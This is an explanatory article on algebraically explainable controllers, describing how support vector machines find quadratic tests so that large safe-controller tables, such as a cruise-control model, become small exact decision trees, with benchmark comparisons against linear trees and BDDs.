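# Algebraically explainable controllers: decision trees with quadratic splits found by support vector machines

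## Safe controllers as tables and as decision trees

A controller maps each state of a system to the set of actions allowed there. Software can construct controllers for cars or heating systems and prove that they never lead to a dangerous state, but these controllers are usually tables, often with millions of rows. Algebraically explainable controllers come from a method that rewrites such a table as a small decision tree, a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests. Some of the tests use quadratic formulas over quantities such as speed and distance. The method finds these formulas with a support vector machine, a learning algorithm that separates two classes of points by the flat boundary with the widest margin. Florian Jüngermann, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger developed the method at the Technical University of Munich.

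### From a model to a lookup table

There are two ways to obtain a controller with a safety guarantee. In verification, an engineer writes the controller, and a model checker (a program that explores the possible behaviours of a mathematical model) determines whether it is safe. In synthesis, the engineer writes only the model and the safety condition, and an algorithm constructs the controller.

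UPPAAL Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University, synthesizes controllers for systems with clocks, costs and chance events. As David, Jensen and colleagues describe in *Uppaal Stratego*, the tool first discards the costs and probabilities, which leaves a game between the controller and an opponent who makes all the uncontrollable moves and may always choose the worst one. A solver then finds the actions after which the opponent can never force a safety violation. The controller uses only these actions, so it is safe by construction. This guarantee is proved for the model, and it holds for a real car only if the model describes the car and the road correctly.

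Speeds and distances vary continuously, so synthesis tools in their basic form round them to a finite grid and list the safe actions for each grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Algebraically explainable controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2023) names two problems with the resulting table. First, it can take up several hundred megabytes, while the chips that have to run it have only a few kilobytes of memory, according to *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021). Second, nobody can read it, which removes one of the few ways to notice that the model was wrong. Engineers often compress the table into a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of tests on single bits. This saves space, but a test on the fourth bit of a speed means little to a human reader.

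A state s is a tuple of values, one for each state variable. If S is the set of states and A the set of actions, a controller is a map C from S to the subsets of A, and C(s) is the set of safe actions in s. This set depends only on the current state, but a designer can include past information in the state where it matters. For example, a controller for watering plants might have the rainfall of each of the last three days as three state variables.

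A controller is deterministic if C(s) contains exactly one action for every s. It is most permissive if it contains every safe action. Determinization turns a permissive controller into a deterministic one by choosing a single action from each C(s). For a safety condition, every such choice is sound because all the candidates are safe. For other goals it may not be. Ashok and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a controller meant to reach a target can fail if the choice always falls on an action that leaves the system where it is.

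*Learning Algebraic Predicates for Explainable Controllers* (Jüngermann, 2021) draws a deterministic and a permissive decision tree for a battery-powered thermostat. The deterministic tree switches everything off when the battery charge is 0.15 or less. Above that charge, it heats at temperatures up to 19 degrees, rests between 19 and 21, and cools above 21. The permissive tree needs one more test because it allows either resting or heating between 19 and 20 degrees, and either resting or cooling between 20 and 21.

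### The cruise control example

The running example in this line of work is a model that UPPAAL publishes on its website. Two cars drive in one lane, and the controller governs the rear one. A state consists of the rear car's speed v, the front car's speed w and the distance d between them. Once per second each car takes an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2, and the rear car has to commit first, without knowledge of the front car's choice. If a is the rear car's acceleration and b the front car's, the state one second later is

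v′ = v + a,  w′ = w + b,  d′ = d + (w − v) + (b − a)/2.

The last formula adds the average of the old and new relative speeds to the distance. The safety condition in the published model is that the distance always stays above 5. In a simulation where the rear car's choices were random, the estimated probability of a violation within 100 seconds was about 85%.

The controller has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose, for example, that both cars drive at speed 10 with a distance of 50, and the rear car accelerates while the front car brakes. After one second the speeds are 12 and 8 and the distance is 48. If the front car keeps braking, the distance then shrinks by 4 every second even though the rear car now brakes too. The model allows negative speeds, which stand for reversing. With a minimum speed of −6, the distance has fallen to 16 by the time both cars reach that speed. From a starting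 distance of 39, the same manoeuvre would end at exactly 5, so accelerating is not safe in that state.

Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger mostly work with a version of the model called cruise_250, in which speeds run from −6 to 20 and the distance sensor reaches 250. It has 320,523 states, and the file that UPPAAL Stratego writes for it is larger than 400 MiB. They count 961,569 safe state-action pairs, which is exactly three times the number of states, and the same ratio holds for the two other versions they list. The figure more likely counts all state-action pairs, safe or unsafe, because the model would not need a safe controller if all three actions were safe in every state.

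Determinization greatly shrinks this table. The technique comes from *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020), an open-source tool that turns controllers into decision trees. The tool counts how often each action occurs among the states still under consideration and gives each state the most frequent of its allowed actions. In the cruise model, braking is safe in every state of the table except at minimum speed, where the car cannot slow down further, so the tool chooses braking almost everywhere. For cruise_250, this produces a tree with 3 nodes (one test and two leaves). The car brakes until it reaches its minimum speed, which in this version of the model means driving in reverse.

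The tree is small, easy to explain and safe, but it is useless because the car is supposed to follow the one in front as closely as safety permits, and the safety condition alone does not require that. According to UPPAAL, the synthesized controller has the same problem, since its safe behaviours include staying at home and driving backwards. Unlike the tree, the full set of safe actions also contains better behaviour. When Stratego searched this set for choices that minimize the distance, the average distance fell from 138 to 24.

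A simple fix is to determinize the controller by always taking the largest safe acceleration. Jüngermann and colleagues mention this, but for this example they prefer to keep every safe action. The controller then works as an emergency braking system that lets a human driver do anything except what could lead to a collision. This choice is based on how people will use the car and is not a general argument against determinization. In a heating system for ten rooms, for example, the determinized tree of Ashok and colleagues had only three tests, which made it easy to see that temperature sensors in two of the rooms were enough.

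Small trees have also exposed mistakes in the cruise model. In the same 2020 paper, a compact tree made the car slow down when the car in front was far away, which led the researchers to a bug. The 2023 article describes a flaw that produces this behaviour. In the older version of the model, a front car travelling at speed 20 could leave sensor range at a distance of 200, and a "new" car could then appear there, reversing at speed 10. A rear car at full speed could not respond safely, so the solver made it slow down in advance. Raising the minimum speed to −6 and extending the sensor range to 250 fixed the problem and produced cruise_250.

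### Learning a tree that fits exactly

A decision tree has a test, or predicate, at each inner node and a set of allowed actions at each leaf. To look up a state, one starts at the root and follows the true or false branch at each test until reaching a leaf. The 2021 paper by Ashok and colleagues gives a toy tree for a fragment of the cruise table. For a state with both speeds at 4 and a distance of 10, the first test (is the car's own speed above 0?) is true and the next (is the front car's speed above 4?) is false. This leads to a leaf that allows braking or holding speed. (The accompanying text also lists accelerating, evidently by mistake.) Such a tree translates directly into nested if-else statements in C, which a small chip can run.

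The learning algorithm begins with all states in a single node. Each distinct set of allowed actions counts as one label, so {−2} and {−2, 0} are as different from each other as two unrelated classes. If all states in a node have the same label, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise the algorithm tries many candidate tests, scores how mixed the labels remain after each, splits the states by the best one and repeats the procedure on both halves. The score is an impurity measure, and the standard choice is entropy:

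H(X) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the labels y and p(y) is the share of states in X that have label y. The score of a test is the average entropy of the two halves, weighted by their sizes. Take eight states, four with one label and four with another, so that the entropy is 1. A test that separates the labels completely scores 0. One that leaves three against one on either side scores about 0.81 and loses.

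This greedy procedure takes the best test at each node and never reconsiders it, so the finished tree may not be the smallest possible. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so an exact search is impractical on tables of this size.

So far this is textbook machine learning, but the rule for when to stop splitting is different. Usually the training data are a noisy sample, and the tree has to predict unseen cases. A tree that reproduces every training example has then also learned the noise, which is called overfitting, so practitioners stop the growth early or prune the tree afterwards. A controller table has no noise and no unseen cases, because it already contains every state of the discretized model. A single wrong leaf can also allow an action that leads to a crash, and the safety proof that came with the table then doesn't hold for the tree. Jüngermann therefore asks for a perfect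 classifier, one that reproduces the exact set of safe actions in every state. Splitting continues until every leaf has zero entropy. A leaf that omits a safe action would still be safe, but the controller would no longer be the most permissive one.

### Three kinds of test

The size of the tree depends heavily on which tests the algorithm may use. Axis-aligned predicates compare one variable with a constant, as in v ≤ 10. They are easy to read and search, because a variable with k different values needs only k − 1 candidate thresholds. Linear predicates compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in 2v − w ≤ 10. There are infinitely many possible weights, so a program has to rely on heuristics to find good ones, and the weights it finds may have no obvious meaning. Algebraic predicates allow any closed-form formula, which can include products, powers or trigonometric functions.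 The algebraic predicates that matter here are quadratic, meaning that the formula is a polynomial of degree two.

Jüngermann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a scatter of red and blue points on a plane. An axis-aligned test divides the plane with a horizontal or vertical line, and separating the colours takes five of these lines because they have to approximate the border with a staircase. Linear tests can slant, so fewer are needed, and an algebraic test can curve along the border.

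The cruise table has a curved border of this kind. A car that brakes at a rate of 2 needs a distance of v²/4 to stop from speed v, so the distance at which accelerating becomes safe depends on the squares of the speeds. UPPAAL queries of the safe controller show the same pattern: when the cars are approaching each other, the smallest safe distance grows quadratically with their relative speed. Axis-aligned and linear tests can still represent the table exactly, since enough small steps will reproduce any border on a finite grid, but the tree then needs a test for every step. A single test with the right formula can replace them, but until 2021 people had to find that formula themselves.

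### From the first trees to the quadratic ones

In 2015 Křetínský, Tomáš Brázdil, Krishnendu Chatterjee and two others proposed using decision trees to represent strategies, another word for controllers, in probabilistic systems. Those trees only approximated the strategy. In *SOS* (2019), Ashok, Křetínský, Weininger and colleagues from Munich and Aalborg converted a cruise control strategy with almost 6 million configurations into a tree and kept its safety guarantee. The tool dtControl followed in 2020, building trees with axis-aligned and linear tests.

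A year later, version 2.0 let experts supply algebraic tests. A user could enter a template such as d + (v − w)·c₀ > c₁ and leave c₀ for the tool to fit. This worked well if the user knew roughly what the answer looked like. That knowledge existed for the cruise model, because a Munich bachelor's thesis of 2019 already contained a compact tree with quadratic tests, derived by hand from the equations of motion. But each new system required the same work again.

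Jüngermann took up this problem in a bachelor's thesis submitted on 4 June 2021, with Křetínský as supervisor and Pranav Ashok and Weininger as advisors. The thesis extended dtControl, which Křetínský and Weininger had both worked on. Jüngermann tried two ways to do without the expert. One combined general equations of motion into ever longer candidate formulas, and the other used a support vector machine to learn quadratic formulas from the table. The preprint, *Algebraically Explainable Controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2022), appeared in August 2022 and presented both. The journal article, published online on 10 August 2023, leaves out the search through equations of motion and concentrates on learning from the table.

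## Finding quadratic tests with a support vector machine

Jüngermann first tried to derive the formulas from physics. The right test for the cruise model follows from the equations of motion, so a program that combines these equations in every possible way should eventually find it. But the number of combinations grows too fast for this to work in practice, so Jüngermann learned the formulas from the table instead.

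### Combining equations of motion

The program starts with two equations: speed = acceleration × time, and distance = ½ × acceleration × time² + speed × time. Solving them for each quantity gives eight identities. The starting values are the three state variables and six constants, such as the minimum speed and the length of a time step. In each round, the program adds and subtracts all pairs of values of the same kind, such as two speeds or two distances, and substitutes the results into the identities to get new values.

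For example, subtracting the rear car's acceleration of 2 from the front car's −2 gives −4, and subtracting the speeds gives w − v. With these values and a time of 1, the distance equation becomes w − v − 2. This is the change in distance during a second in which the front car brakes and the rear car accelerates. The program can turn any such expression into a test by comparing it with a constant.

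One round produced 3,604 candidates, and Jüngermann estimates that a second would produce about 10¹⁸. Reaching the formula that people had derived by hand takes seven rounds. Without sums and differences, there are 66 candidates after one round and 10,568 after two, but the derivation needs sums and differences throughout.

Jüngermann still tried the available candidates on cruise_250, together with axis-aligned tests. The set of 66 gave a tree with 655 nodes, the full first round gave 395, and the set of 10,568 gave 269. The last tree is smaller than the 369-node tree with linear tests, but it took more than twelve hours to build instead of one minute. It is also unclear whether the physics helped, because with 10,000 formulas to choose from, some may separate the states well by chance.

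A search of this size has to discard useless expressions early, but scoring each one by its impurity doesn't work here. The hand-derived formula is a sum of several distances, each of which separates the states badly on its own. Only the sum separates them perfectly, so a filter based on impurity would discard the distances that the program needs.

The program can also derive the same test in more than one way, and some derivations make no sense. In the example, −4 is the difference between the braking and acceleration rates, but the program can also get −4 by adding the braking rate to itself, which has no meaning in this situation. Jüngermann concludes that a person would have to pick the sensible derivation, or that the program would need more information about the model.

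### Separating the states instead of fitting a curve

The table shows where one set of allowed actions ends and another begins. To learn this border, the method picks one label and marks all states that have it with +1 and all others with −1. It then looks for a quadratic formula that is positive on one group and negative on the other. It repeats this for every label in the node, so each node gets several candidate formulas.

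dtControl already had a method for finding unknown coefficients. Weinhuber (2020), in *Learning Domain-Specific Predicates in Decision Trees for Explainable Controller Representation*, used least-squares curve fitting, which chooses the coefficients so that the values of the formula come as close as possible to +1 and −1. Jüngermann gave this method a general quadratic formula for the cruise table, and it failed to find the right test.

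Least squares can misplace the border because it penalizes every deviation from +1 or −1, including deviations on the correct side. Suppose five states lie on a line, with those at 1 and 2 marked −1 and those at 3, 4 and 20 marked +1. Any threshold between 2 and 3 separates the two groups. The least-squares line is 0.072x − 0.232, which changes sign at about 3.2 and so puts the state at 3 on the wrong side. The state at 20 flattens the line, although it has no bearing on where the border should be.

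Weinhuber had noticed this mismatch. A formula splits the states perfectly if it has the right signs, whatever its exact values. The thesis proposed a fitting method that would score the split instead of the squared error. The existing method could fail even on simple thresholds. When Weinhuber used it to imitate axis-aligned tests on two cruise tables, the trees were 99.99% accurate, too low to preserve the safety guarantee.

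A support vector machine solves the problem that the tree actually poses. Its boundary consists of all points x with

c · x = θ,

where c is a list of weights, one for each variable, c · x is the weighted sum, and θ is a threshold. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, in three a plane. If the two groups can be separated at all, there are usually infinitely many boundaries that do it, and the machine chooses the one with the widest empty strip around it.

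To turn this into a calculation, one scales c and θ so that c · x − θ is exactly +1 or −1 at the states closest to the boundary. If yᵢ is the mark of state xᵢ, every state then satisfies

yᵢ(c · xᵢ − θ) ≥ 1,

and the strip has width 2/‖c‖, where ‖c‖ is the length of the weight vector. The widest strip therefore belongs to the smallest ‖c‖, and the machine minimizes ½‖c‖² under these conditions. In the five-state example, the solution is 2x = 5. The states at 2 and 3 give −1 and +1, the strip has width 1, and the threshold is 2.5. Moving the last state from 20 to 200 would change nothing, because only the closest states (the support vectors) determine the boundary.

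Often no boundary separates the groups completely. The machine then allows violations but adds a penalty for each state inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. dtControl uses the square of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(c · xᵢ − θ)) as the penalty. An imperfect test can still be useful in a tree, because tests further down can separate the states it leaves mixed.

### Squares and products as extra columns

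The boundary is still flat, but the cruise table requires a curved one. The usual remedy is a kernel, a function that lets the support vector machine work in a larger space without computing the coordinates there. For quadratic boundaries, the kernel of two states x and z is (1 + x · z)². With two variables, it equals the dot product of two vectors with six entries each.

Kernels are useful for images or text, where each example can have as many measurements as there are examples, but a controller has few variables and many states. Training with a kernel compares states in pairs, and the 320,523 states of cruise_250 form about 51 billion pairs. The kernel algorithms in scikit-learn, an open-source machine-learning library, did not finish within an hour on the cruise table.

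Jüngermann and colleagues therefore write the larger space out. They add a column to the table for each square and each product of two variables, so that a cruise state (v, w, d) becomes

(v, w, d, vw, vd, wd, v², w², d²).

A linear support vector machine can then run on the new table, with training time that grows almost in proportion to the number of states. The linear boundary it finds in the nine columns is a quadratic formula in the original three variables. For n variables, the table has n original columns, n squares and n(n − 1)/2 products, or n(n + 3)/2 columns in total. This is 9 for three variables and 65 for ten.

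One variable is enough to see how this works. Suppose that x takes the values 1 to 7 and that only the states 3, 4 and 5 have the label in question. No single threshold on x can isolate them because there are other states on both sides. Adding the column x² turns the states into points on a parabola: (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on up to (7, 49). The straight line

x² = 8x − 13.5

now separates the groups. At x = 3 and x = 5 the parabola is 1.5 below the line, at x = 2 and x = 6 it is 1.5 above, and this line also has the widest margin. In terms of x alone, the test is x² − 8x + 13.5 ≤ 0, which is true between about 2.4 and 5.6. A tree with axis-aligned tests would need two thresholds for the same job.

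Before training, the program rescales every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because d² can reach 62,500 in cruise_250 while v never exceeds 20. The weights of the trained machine are the coefficients of the polynomial in the rescaled columns, so the program only has to undo the rescaling to get the formula.

Bennett and Blue had already put support vector machines inside the nodes of decision trees in 1998. According to Jüngermann and colleagues, the two wanted trees that predict new data well and did not turn the result back into a formula. Such trees may also lose the safety guarantee.

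The method also allows polynomials of higher degree, but Jüngermann and colleagues stop at degree two because a cubic formula in five variables already has 55 terms, and in their experience the gain does not justify the extra length. Other functions are harder to include. Given a column for sin(x), the support vector machine could find a coefficient in front of the sine, but not the right c in sin(cx).

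### Shortening the formulas

The raw formulas are hard to read. UPPAAL Stratego exports seven variables for the cruise model, although only the two speeds and the distance matter. The formulas initially have up to 25 terms, with coefficients such as 0.002239, and the program simplifies them in several steps.

The program first tries to remove whole variables. It takes one out of the table and looks for collisions, which are states that have become identical but have different labels. If there are none, the other variables determine the allowed actions, and the program can drop that variable. It has to remove variables one at a time because, when two contain the same information, either can be removed but removing both would cause collisions. The order can also affect the result, since removing one of the two may leave a table that a straight boundary can separate, while removing the other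 does not. In the cruise model, this step removes the four extra variables and leaves the nine columns listed above.

The program next tries to remove single terms. A support vector machine only maximizes the margin, so it may include a tiny coefficient for d² that widens the strip slightly, even if the true border has no such term. The width of the strip does not matter for a controller as long as every state stays on its side. The program therefore deletes the term with the smallest coefficient and trains again, so that the other coefficients can compensate. If the new formula classifies the states as before, the term stays out and the program tries the next one. This step can remove more than the collision test does because it uses only the states in the current node and has to separate only one label.

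The program then multiplies the whole formula by a constant so that the coefficient closest to 1 becomes 1. For example, 0.5x + 0.1y ≤ 0.3 becomes the equivalent test x + 0.2y ≤ 0.6.

Finally, it rounds each coefficient, trying the coarsest value first. For a coefficient of 8.165839, it tries 10, then 8, then 8.2, and keeps the first value that leaves every state's classification unchanged. This step requires no retraining. In the one-variable example, rounding 13.5 to 10 would put the states 2 and 6 on the wrong side, but 14 works, so the test becomes x² − 8x + 14 ≤ 0.

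Rounding the coefficients reduces the margin between the border and the nearest states. A state may then lie so close to the border that a small floating-point error, which can arise when the program converts the coefficients back to the original units, puts it on the wrong side. The program therefore overshoots slightly when it tests a rounded value. For example, to replace 2.953 by 3, it tests 3.00001.

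In rare cases, training also produces coefficients around 10¹⁸, at which ordinary computer arithmetic loses the smaller terms. In the remedy described in the preprint by Jüngermann and colleagues, the program adds two artificial points for each column, both at the same place, one marked +1 and the other −1. One of them is always on the wrong side, and its penalty grows with its distance from the boundary as measured by the formula, which pushes the coefficients down. These points have a thousandth of the normal weight, so they hardly disturb the training. If a nonzero coefficient is still larger than 10⁷ or smaller than 10⁻⁷ in absolute value, the program moves it within these limits, even though this may change how the test classifies some states.

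These precautions are heuristics, and the guarantee comes from a check of the finished tree. dtControl runs every state in the table through the tree, using the coefficients that it will print, and reports an error rate if any state reaches a wrong leaf. If there are no errors, the tree allows exactly the same actions as the table in every listed state, so whatever the synthesis tool proved about the table also holds for the tree. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the precautions, the support vector machine or the rounding.

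The check compares the tree only with the table, so it cannot detect a mistake in the model. It also covers only the grid points. The formula gives an answer for a speed of 7.3, but the table has no row to compare it with.

### Choosing between candidate tests

The candidates at each node are now the axis-aligned tests and one quadratic test per label. The standard way to rank them is by the weighted entropy of the two subsets each test produces, but Jüngermann found that this can make the tree larger than necessary.

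In an example with 20 states, 4 are blue, 8 are red and 8 are orange. Test A separates the blue states from all others. Test B puts the red states on one side and the orange ones on the other, with 2 blue states on each side. After A, one side contains only blue states and the other contains 8 red and 8 orange ones, so the entropy is (16/20) · 1 = 0.80. After B, each side contains 8 states of one colour and 2 blue ones, so the entropy is 0.72 and B ranks first by entropy.

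For a tree that must be exact, B is the wrong first test because the tree then has to separate the blue states twice. If A comes first, the blue states form a leaf and B separates the remaining states, which gives two tests and three leaves, or 5 nodes. If B comes first, both halves still contain blue states and each needs its own copy of A, which gives three tests and four leaves, or 7 nodes.

Min-label entropy takes this into account. Let K(p) = −p log₂ p, which is the contribution of a single label with share p to the ordinary entropy. For a test that splits the states X into X₁ and X₂, the new measure is

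H* = min over all labels y of [ (|X₁|/|X|) · K(p₁(y)) + (|X₂|/|X|) · K(p₂(y)) ],

where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the shares of label y in the two halves. Ordinary entropy adds up the expression in brackets over all labels, while min-label entropy keeps only the smallest value. For the 20 states, the values are:

| Test | Blue | Red | Orange | Entropy (sum) | Min-label entropy (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
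| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

A test that isolates one label completely always scores 0, so the algorithm will choose it over any test that doesn't. This matters most when some labels have many more states than others. In the cruise table, the label that allows all three actions has 20 times as many states as any other, and ordinary entropy gives little weight to the labels with few states.

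However, the new measure tends to produce long chains in which each test splits off one label. With four equally common labels, it prefers a test that isolates one to a test that puts two on each side, although the second gives a more balanced tree that might be easier to follow. The measure is also a poor guide when no test isolates a label. If a label makes up a thousandth of the states in a node, that label's value is at most 0.01 for every possible split, so the minimum is always close to zero and shows little about how well a split separates the common labels.

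The last adjustment is a priority for each type of test. Weinhuber had introduced this in dtControl as a simple division:

adjusted impurity = impurity / priority.

The algorithm picks the test with the lowest adjusted impurity. If axis-aligned tests have priority 1 and quadratic tests have priority 0.1, it picks a quadratic test only if its impurity is less than a tenth of the best axis-aligned test's. For example, a quadratic test with an impurity of 0.05 has an adjusted impurity of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the algorithm prefers an axis-aligned test with an impurity of 0.4.

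One reason for this handicap is that simple tests are easier to read. The other comes from the cruise model, where a car at top speed cannot accelerate, however far away the next car is. While these states are in the node, a quadratic formula for safe acceleration gets a few of them wrong. Its impurity is then low but not zero so, with its low priority, it comes after a simple test such as v ≤ 19, which removes the exceptions. The quadratic formula can then isolate its label completely, which makes its impurity 0, so dividing by the priority has no effect.

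## How much smaller the trees become

With all of these adjustments, the method produces a tree with 11 nodes for cruise_250. The same table needs 869 nodes with axis-aligned tests, and no exact tree can have fewer than 9.

### The smallest possible tree

The lower bound comes from counting leaves. Each leaf holds one set of allowed actions, so if U is the collection of distinct sets that occur in the table, an exact tree needs at least |U| leaves. A binary tree with n leaves always has n − 1 inner nodes, which gives a minimum of

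2|U| − 1

nodes. The table for cruise_250 contains five distinct sets: {−2}, {0}, {0, 2}, {−2, 0} and {−2, 0, 2}. The two sets without −2 belong to cars at minimum speed. The bound is therefore 2 · 5 − 1 = 9.

If a test could be any function of the state, a tree could always reach this bound by splitting off one label at a time. A tree with quadratic tests may not be able to reach it, and doing so is not always desirable. For example, the 11-node tree has two leaves with the set {−2, 0}, one for cars at top speed, which cannot accelerate, and one for cars that could accelerate but are too close to the car in front. Jüngermann and colleagues would not want to merge these leaves, because the reasons for not accelerating differ.

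The bound also assumes that every test has two outcomes. dtControl can split some variables into more than two branches, and for one planning puzzle this gives a tree with 373 nodes, fewer than the bound of 481.

### From 869 nodes to 11

The cruise model shows how much each part of the method contributes. The second version in the table, cruise_300, has a longer sensor range and 500,920 states. Its bound is also 9.

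| Tests | Impurity measure | Priority of quadratic tests | cruise_250 | cruise_300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned | entropy | – | 869 | 1,157 |
| Axis-aligned and linear | entropy | – | 369 | 467 |
| Axis-aligned and quadratic | entropy | 1 | 37 | 59 |
| Axis-aligned and quadratic | min-label entropy | 1 | 25 | 23 |
| Axis-aligned and quadratic | entropy | 0.1 | 353 | 521 |
| Axis-aligned and quadratic | min-label entropy | 0.1 | 11 | 13 |

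The quadratic tests account for most of the reduction. Giving them low priority helps only with min-label entropy; with ordinary entropy, it increases the tree for cruise_250 from 37 nodes to 353. The definitions suggest why. A quadratic test that isolates one of five labels leaves the other four mixed, so its ordinary entropy is above zero, and dividing by the priority of 0.1 makes it ten times as large. The algorithm will then often choose an axis-aligned test instead. Min-label entropy gives the same quadratic test a score of 0, which stays 0 after the division.

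Min-label entropy does not help by itself either. With axis-aligned tests only, it increases the tree for cruise_250 from 869 nodes to 1,067.

Jüngermann and his co-authors developed these heuristics mainly on the cruise model, so a good result there is unsurprising, and the other benchmarks are a better test.

### Results on 28 controllers

Jüngermann and colleagues used 28 controllers. Nine are for physical systems, including the two versions of cruise, and 19 come from a public collection of probabilistic models such as network protocols and planning puzzles. Each run had a limit of three hours on a server with 250 GB of memory. They did not determinize the controllers, so the trees had to reproduce every allowed action. This matters only for the nine physical systems, because the other 19 were solved with the model checker Storm, which exports just one action per state, as Chakraborty,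 Dubslaff and colleagues point out in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025).

For each controller, the researchers built quadratic trees with both impurity measures and with priorities of 1 and 0.1, and kept the smallest. They compared it with the smallest tree from three methods for finding linear tests. The quadratic tree had the minimum possible size in 10 cases, and the linear tree did in 2. The quadratic tree was no larger than the linear tree in 25 cases and less than half its size in 8, including both versions of cruise.

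The quadratic tree was smaller in 22 of the 25 cases and tied with the linear tree in 2. For the other one, the controller truck_trailer, neither method finished in time. The linear tree was better in the three cases outside these 25. It was smaller by 18 nodes for helicopter and by about 6% for the planning problem cdrive. For a traffic model with 16.6 million states, the quadratic method ran out of time, while the linear method produced a tree with 8,953 nodes.

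The next table shows six of the controllers. Each tree size is the best result with either impurity measure, and the last column gives the size of a binary decision diagram (BDD).

| Controller | States | Minimum | Axis-aligned | Linear | Quadratic | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10rooms (heating for ten rooms) | 26,244 | 49 | 17,297 | 107 | 49 | 168 |
| dcdc (a voltage converter) | 593,089 | 5 | 265 | 139 | 129 | 575 |
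| helicopter (flight control) | 280,539 | 475 | 6,339 | 3,769 | 3,787 | 1,348 |
| aircraft (a landing manoeuvre) | 2,135,056 | 31 | 915,877 | 916,685 | 602,335 | 177,332 |
| truck_trailer (a truck with a trailer) | 1,386,211 | 1,839 | 338,283 | timeout | timeout | 36,169 |
| elevators (a planning puzzle) | 14,742 | 129 | 16,341 | 9,865 | 1,919 | 6,750 |

How much quadratic tests shrink the tree varies a lot. For elevators, the axis-aligned tree has more nodes than the table has states, and quadratic tests reduce it to about an eighth of its size. For dcdc, they save only 10 nodes compared with linear tests, and the tree is still far above the minimum of 5. The quadratic tree for aircraft is a third smaller than the linear one, but it has about 300,000 leaves for only 16 distinct action sets. With roughly one leaf for every seven states, it hardly summarizes the table.

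### A like-for-like comparison

The count of 10 against 2 is too favourable to the quadratic trees, because they could use either impurity measure while the linear trees in that comparison used only ordinary entropy. The article's appendix also lists linear trees built with min-label entropy, and these reach the minimum for three more controllers, the network protocols zeroconf, beb and csma. When both kinds of tree can use either measure, the count is 10 against 5.

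The other two results change less. The quadratic tree is still smaller or equal in 25 cases, though now with 5 ties and 19 smaller trees, and it is still less than half the size in the same 8 cases. Picking the best of several settings is fair in itself, since every tree is exact and anyone can count its nodes; it only takes more computing time. A single setting, min-label entropy with priority 1, reaches all ten minima.

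The node count also doesn't reflect the length of the tests. The quadratic tree for 10rooms has 24 tests with up to 35 terms each, or at most 840 terms. The best linear tree has 53 tests with up to 10 terms each, or at most 530. The quadratic tree has fewer than half as many nodes, but it may not take up less memory.

BDDs are smaller than the best quadratic tree for helicopter, aircraft and pnueli-zuck, a protocol that stops several processes from using a resource at the same time. For pnueli-zuck, the BDD has 50,128 nodes and the quadratic tree has 83,219. The quadratic method failed on truck_trailer, which does have a BDD, and neither method could handle the traffic model. The quadratic tree is smaller in the other 23 cases. In the thesis, Jüngermann acknowledges the results for helicopter and aircraft and suggests that these systems may need other types of functions or a better impurity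 measure.

Part of the difference comes from how nodes are counted. A BDD stores each final answer once, but a tree repeats it at every leaf that needs it. If only the tests count, the tree for pnueli-zuck has 41,609 nodes and is smaller than the BDD. The trees for helicopter and aircraft are still larger than their BDDs.

### Where the heuristics fail

Min-label entropy made the quadratic tree smaller for 14 of the 17 controllers that allow a fair comparison, where the tree was not already at its minimum size and both runs finished. The exceptions are dcdc, aircraft and pnueli-zuck. With axis-aligned or linear tests, the measure helped in only 30 of 106 cases, perhaps because these tests can rarely isolate a whole label.

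Min-label entropy also caused five timeouts on controllers that the method could handle with ordinary entropy. Jüngermann and colleagues suspect this is because min-label entropy tends to produce line-shaped trees, for which the program has to process most of the states again at each step.

For a table with 64 equally common labels, a balanced tree halves the states at every level and has six levels, so the program processes the equivalent of six full tables. A line removes only one sixty-fourth of the table at a time, so the program processes about 32 full tables. The real difference is larger because the method trains a separate support vector machine for each label in a node. If the training time of each machine is proportional to the number of states, the line takes about 11 times as long to train as the balanced tree.

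Low priority is less useful outside the cruise model. According to the article, it helped in only two other cases, dcdc and a job-scheduling model. The appendix shows two more. Low priority reduced the tree for ij.10, a protocol for passing tokens between processes, from 177 nodes to 141, and it gave the smallest tree for a wireless network. For most complex models, it seems better to take the best available test than to deal with the exceptions first.

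### Sharing repeated parts

A tree cannot share parts between branches, so if two branches need the same series of tests, the tree contains that series twice. BDDs avoid this, but their tests on single bits are hard to read. The predicate decision diagrams of Chakraborty, Křetínský and colleagues combine the readable tests of a tree with the sharing of a BDD.

The program first learns an ordinary tree with dtControl. It then treats each distinct test, such as x > 2, as a yes-or-no variable and builds a binary decision diagram from these variables. All paths must use the tests in the same order, so the program can merge identical parts. It then swaps neighbouring tests in the order to see whether the diagram gets smaller.

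Two more steps remove unnecessary branches. The fixed order can create impossible paths, such as one on which x > 2 is true and x > 0 is false, and the program detects and deletes these. Many combinations of values also never occur in the table. The diagram may return any answer for them, so the program can merge parts that differ only in those cases.

The researchers tested this on 25 controllers from the dtControl collection, leaving out aircraft and truck_trailer. By geometric mean, the diagrams had 16% fewer tests than the trees and 77% fewer than ordinary BDDs. The 16% depends heavily on 10rooms, where the number of tests fell from 8,648 to 344. Without this controller, the reduction is only about 4%. The diagrams were smaller than the trees in 8 cases, equal in 8 and larger in 9. In the worst case, a planning puzzle with exploding blocks, the diagram was 46% larger because the fixed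 order added more tests than sharing removed.

These diagrams use only axis-aligned tests. The program also supports linear ones, but in early experiments they led to less sharing and larger diagrams. Quadratic tests could well have the same problem, since a formula fitted to the states in one node is unlikely to appear elsewhere. For 10rooms, the quadratic tree is still much smaller, with 24 tests against 344.

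### Giving up some optimality

The methods so far reproduce the table exactly. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement for Markov decision processes, where each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. A controller for such a model has a value, for example the probability of reaching a goal from the initial state. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the tool looks for a small tree whose value is within ε of the best possible value.

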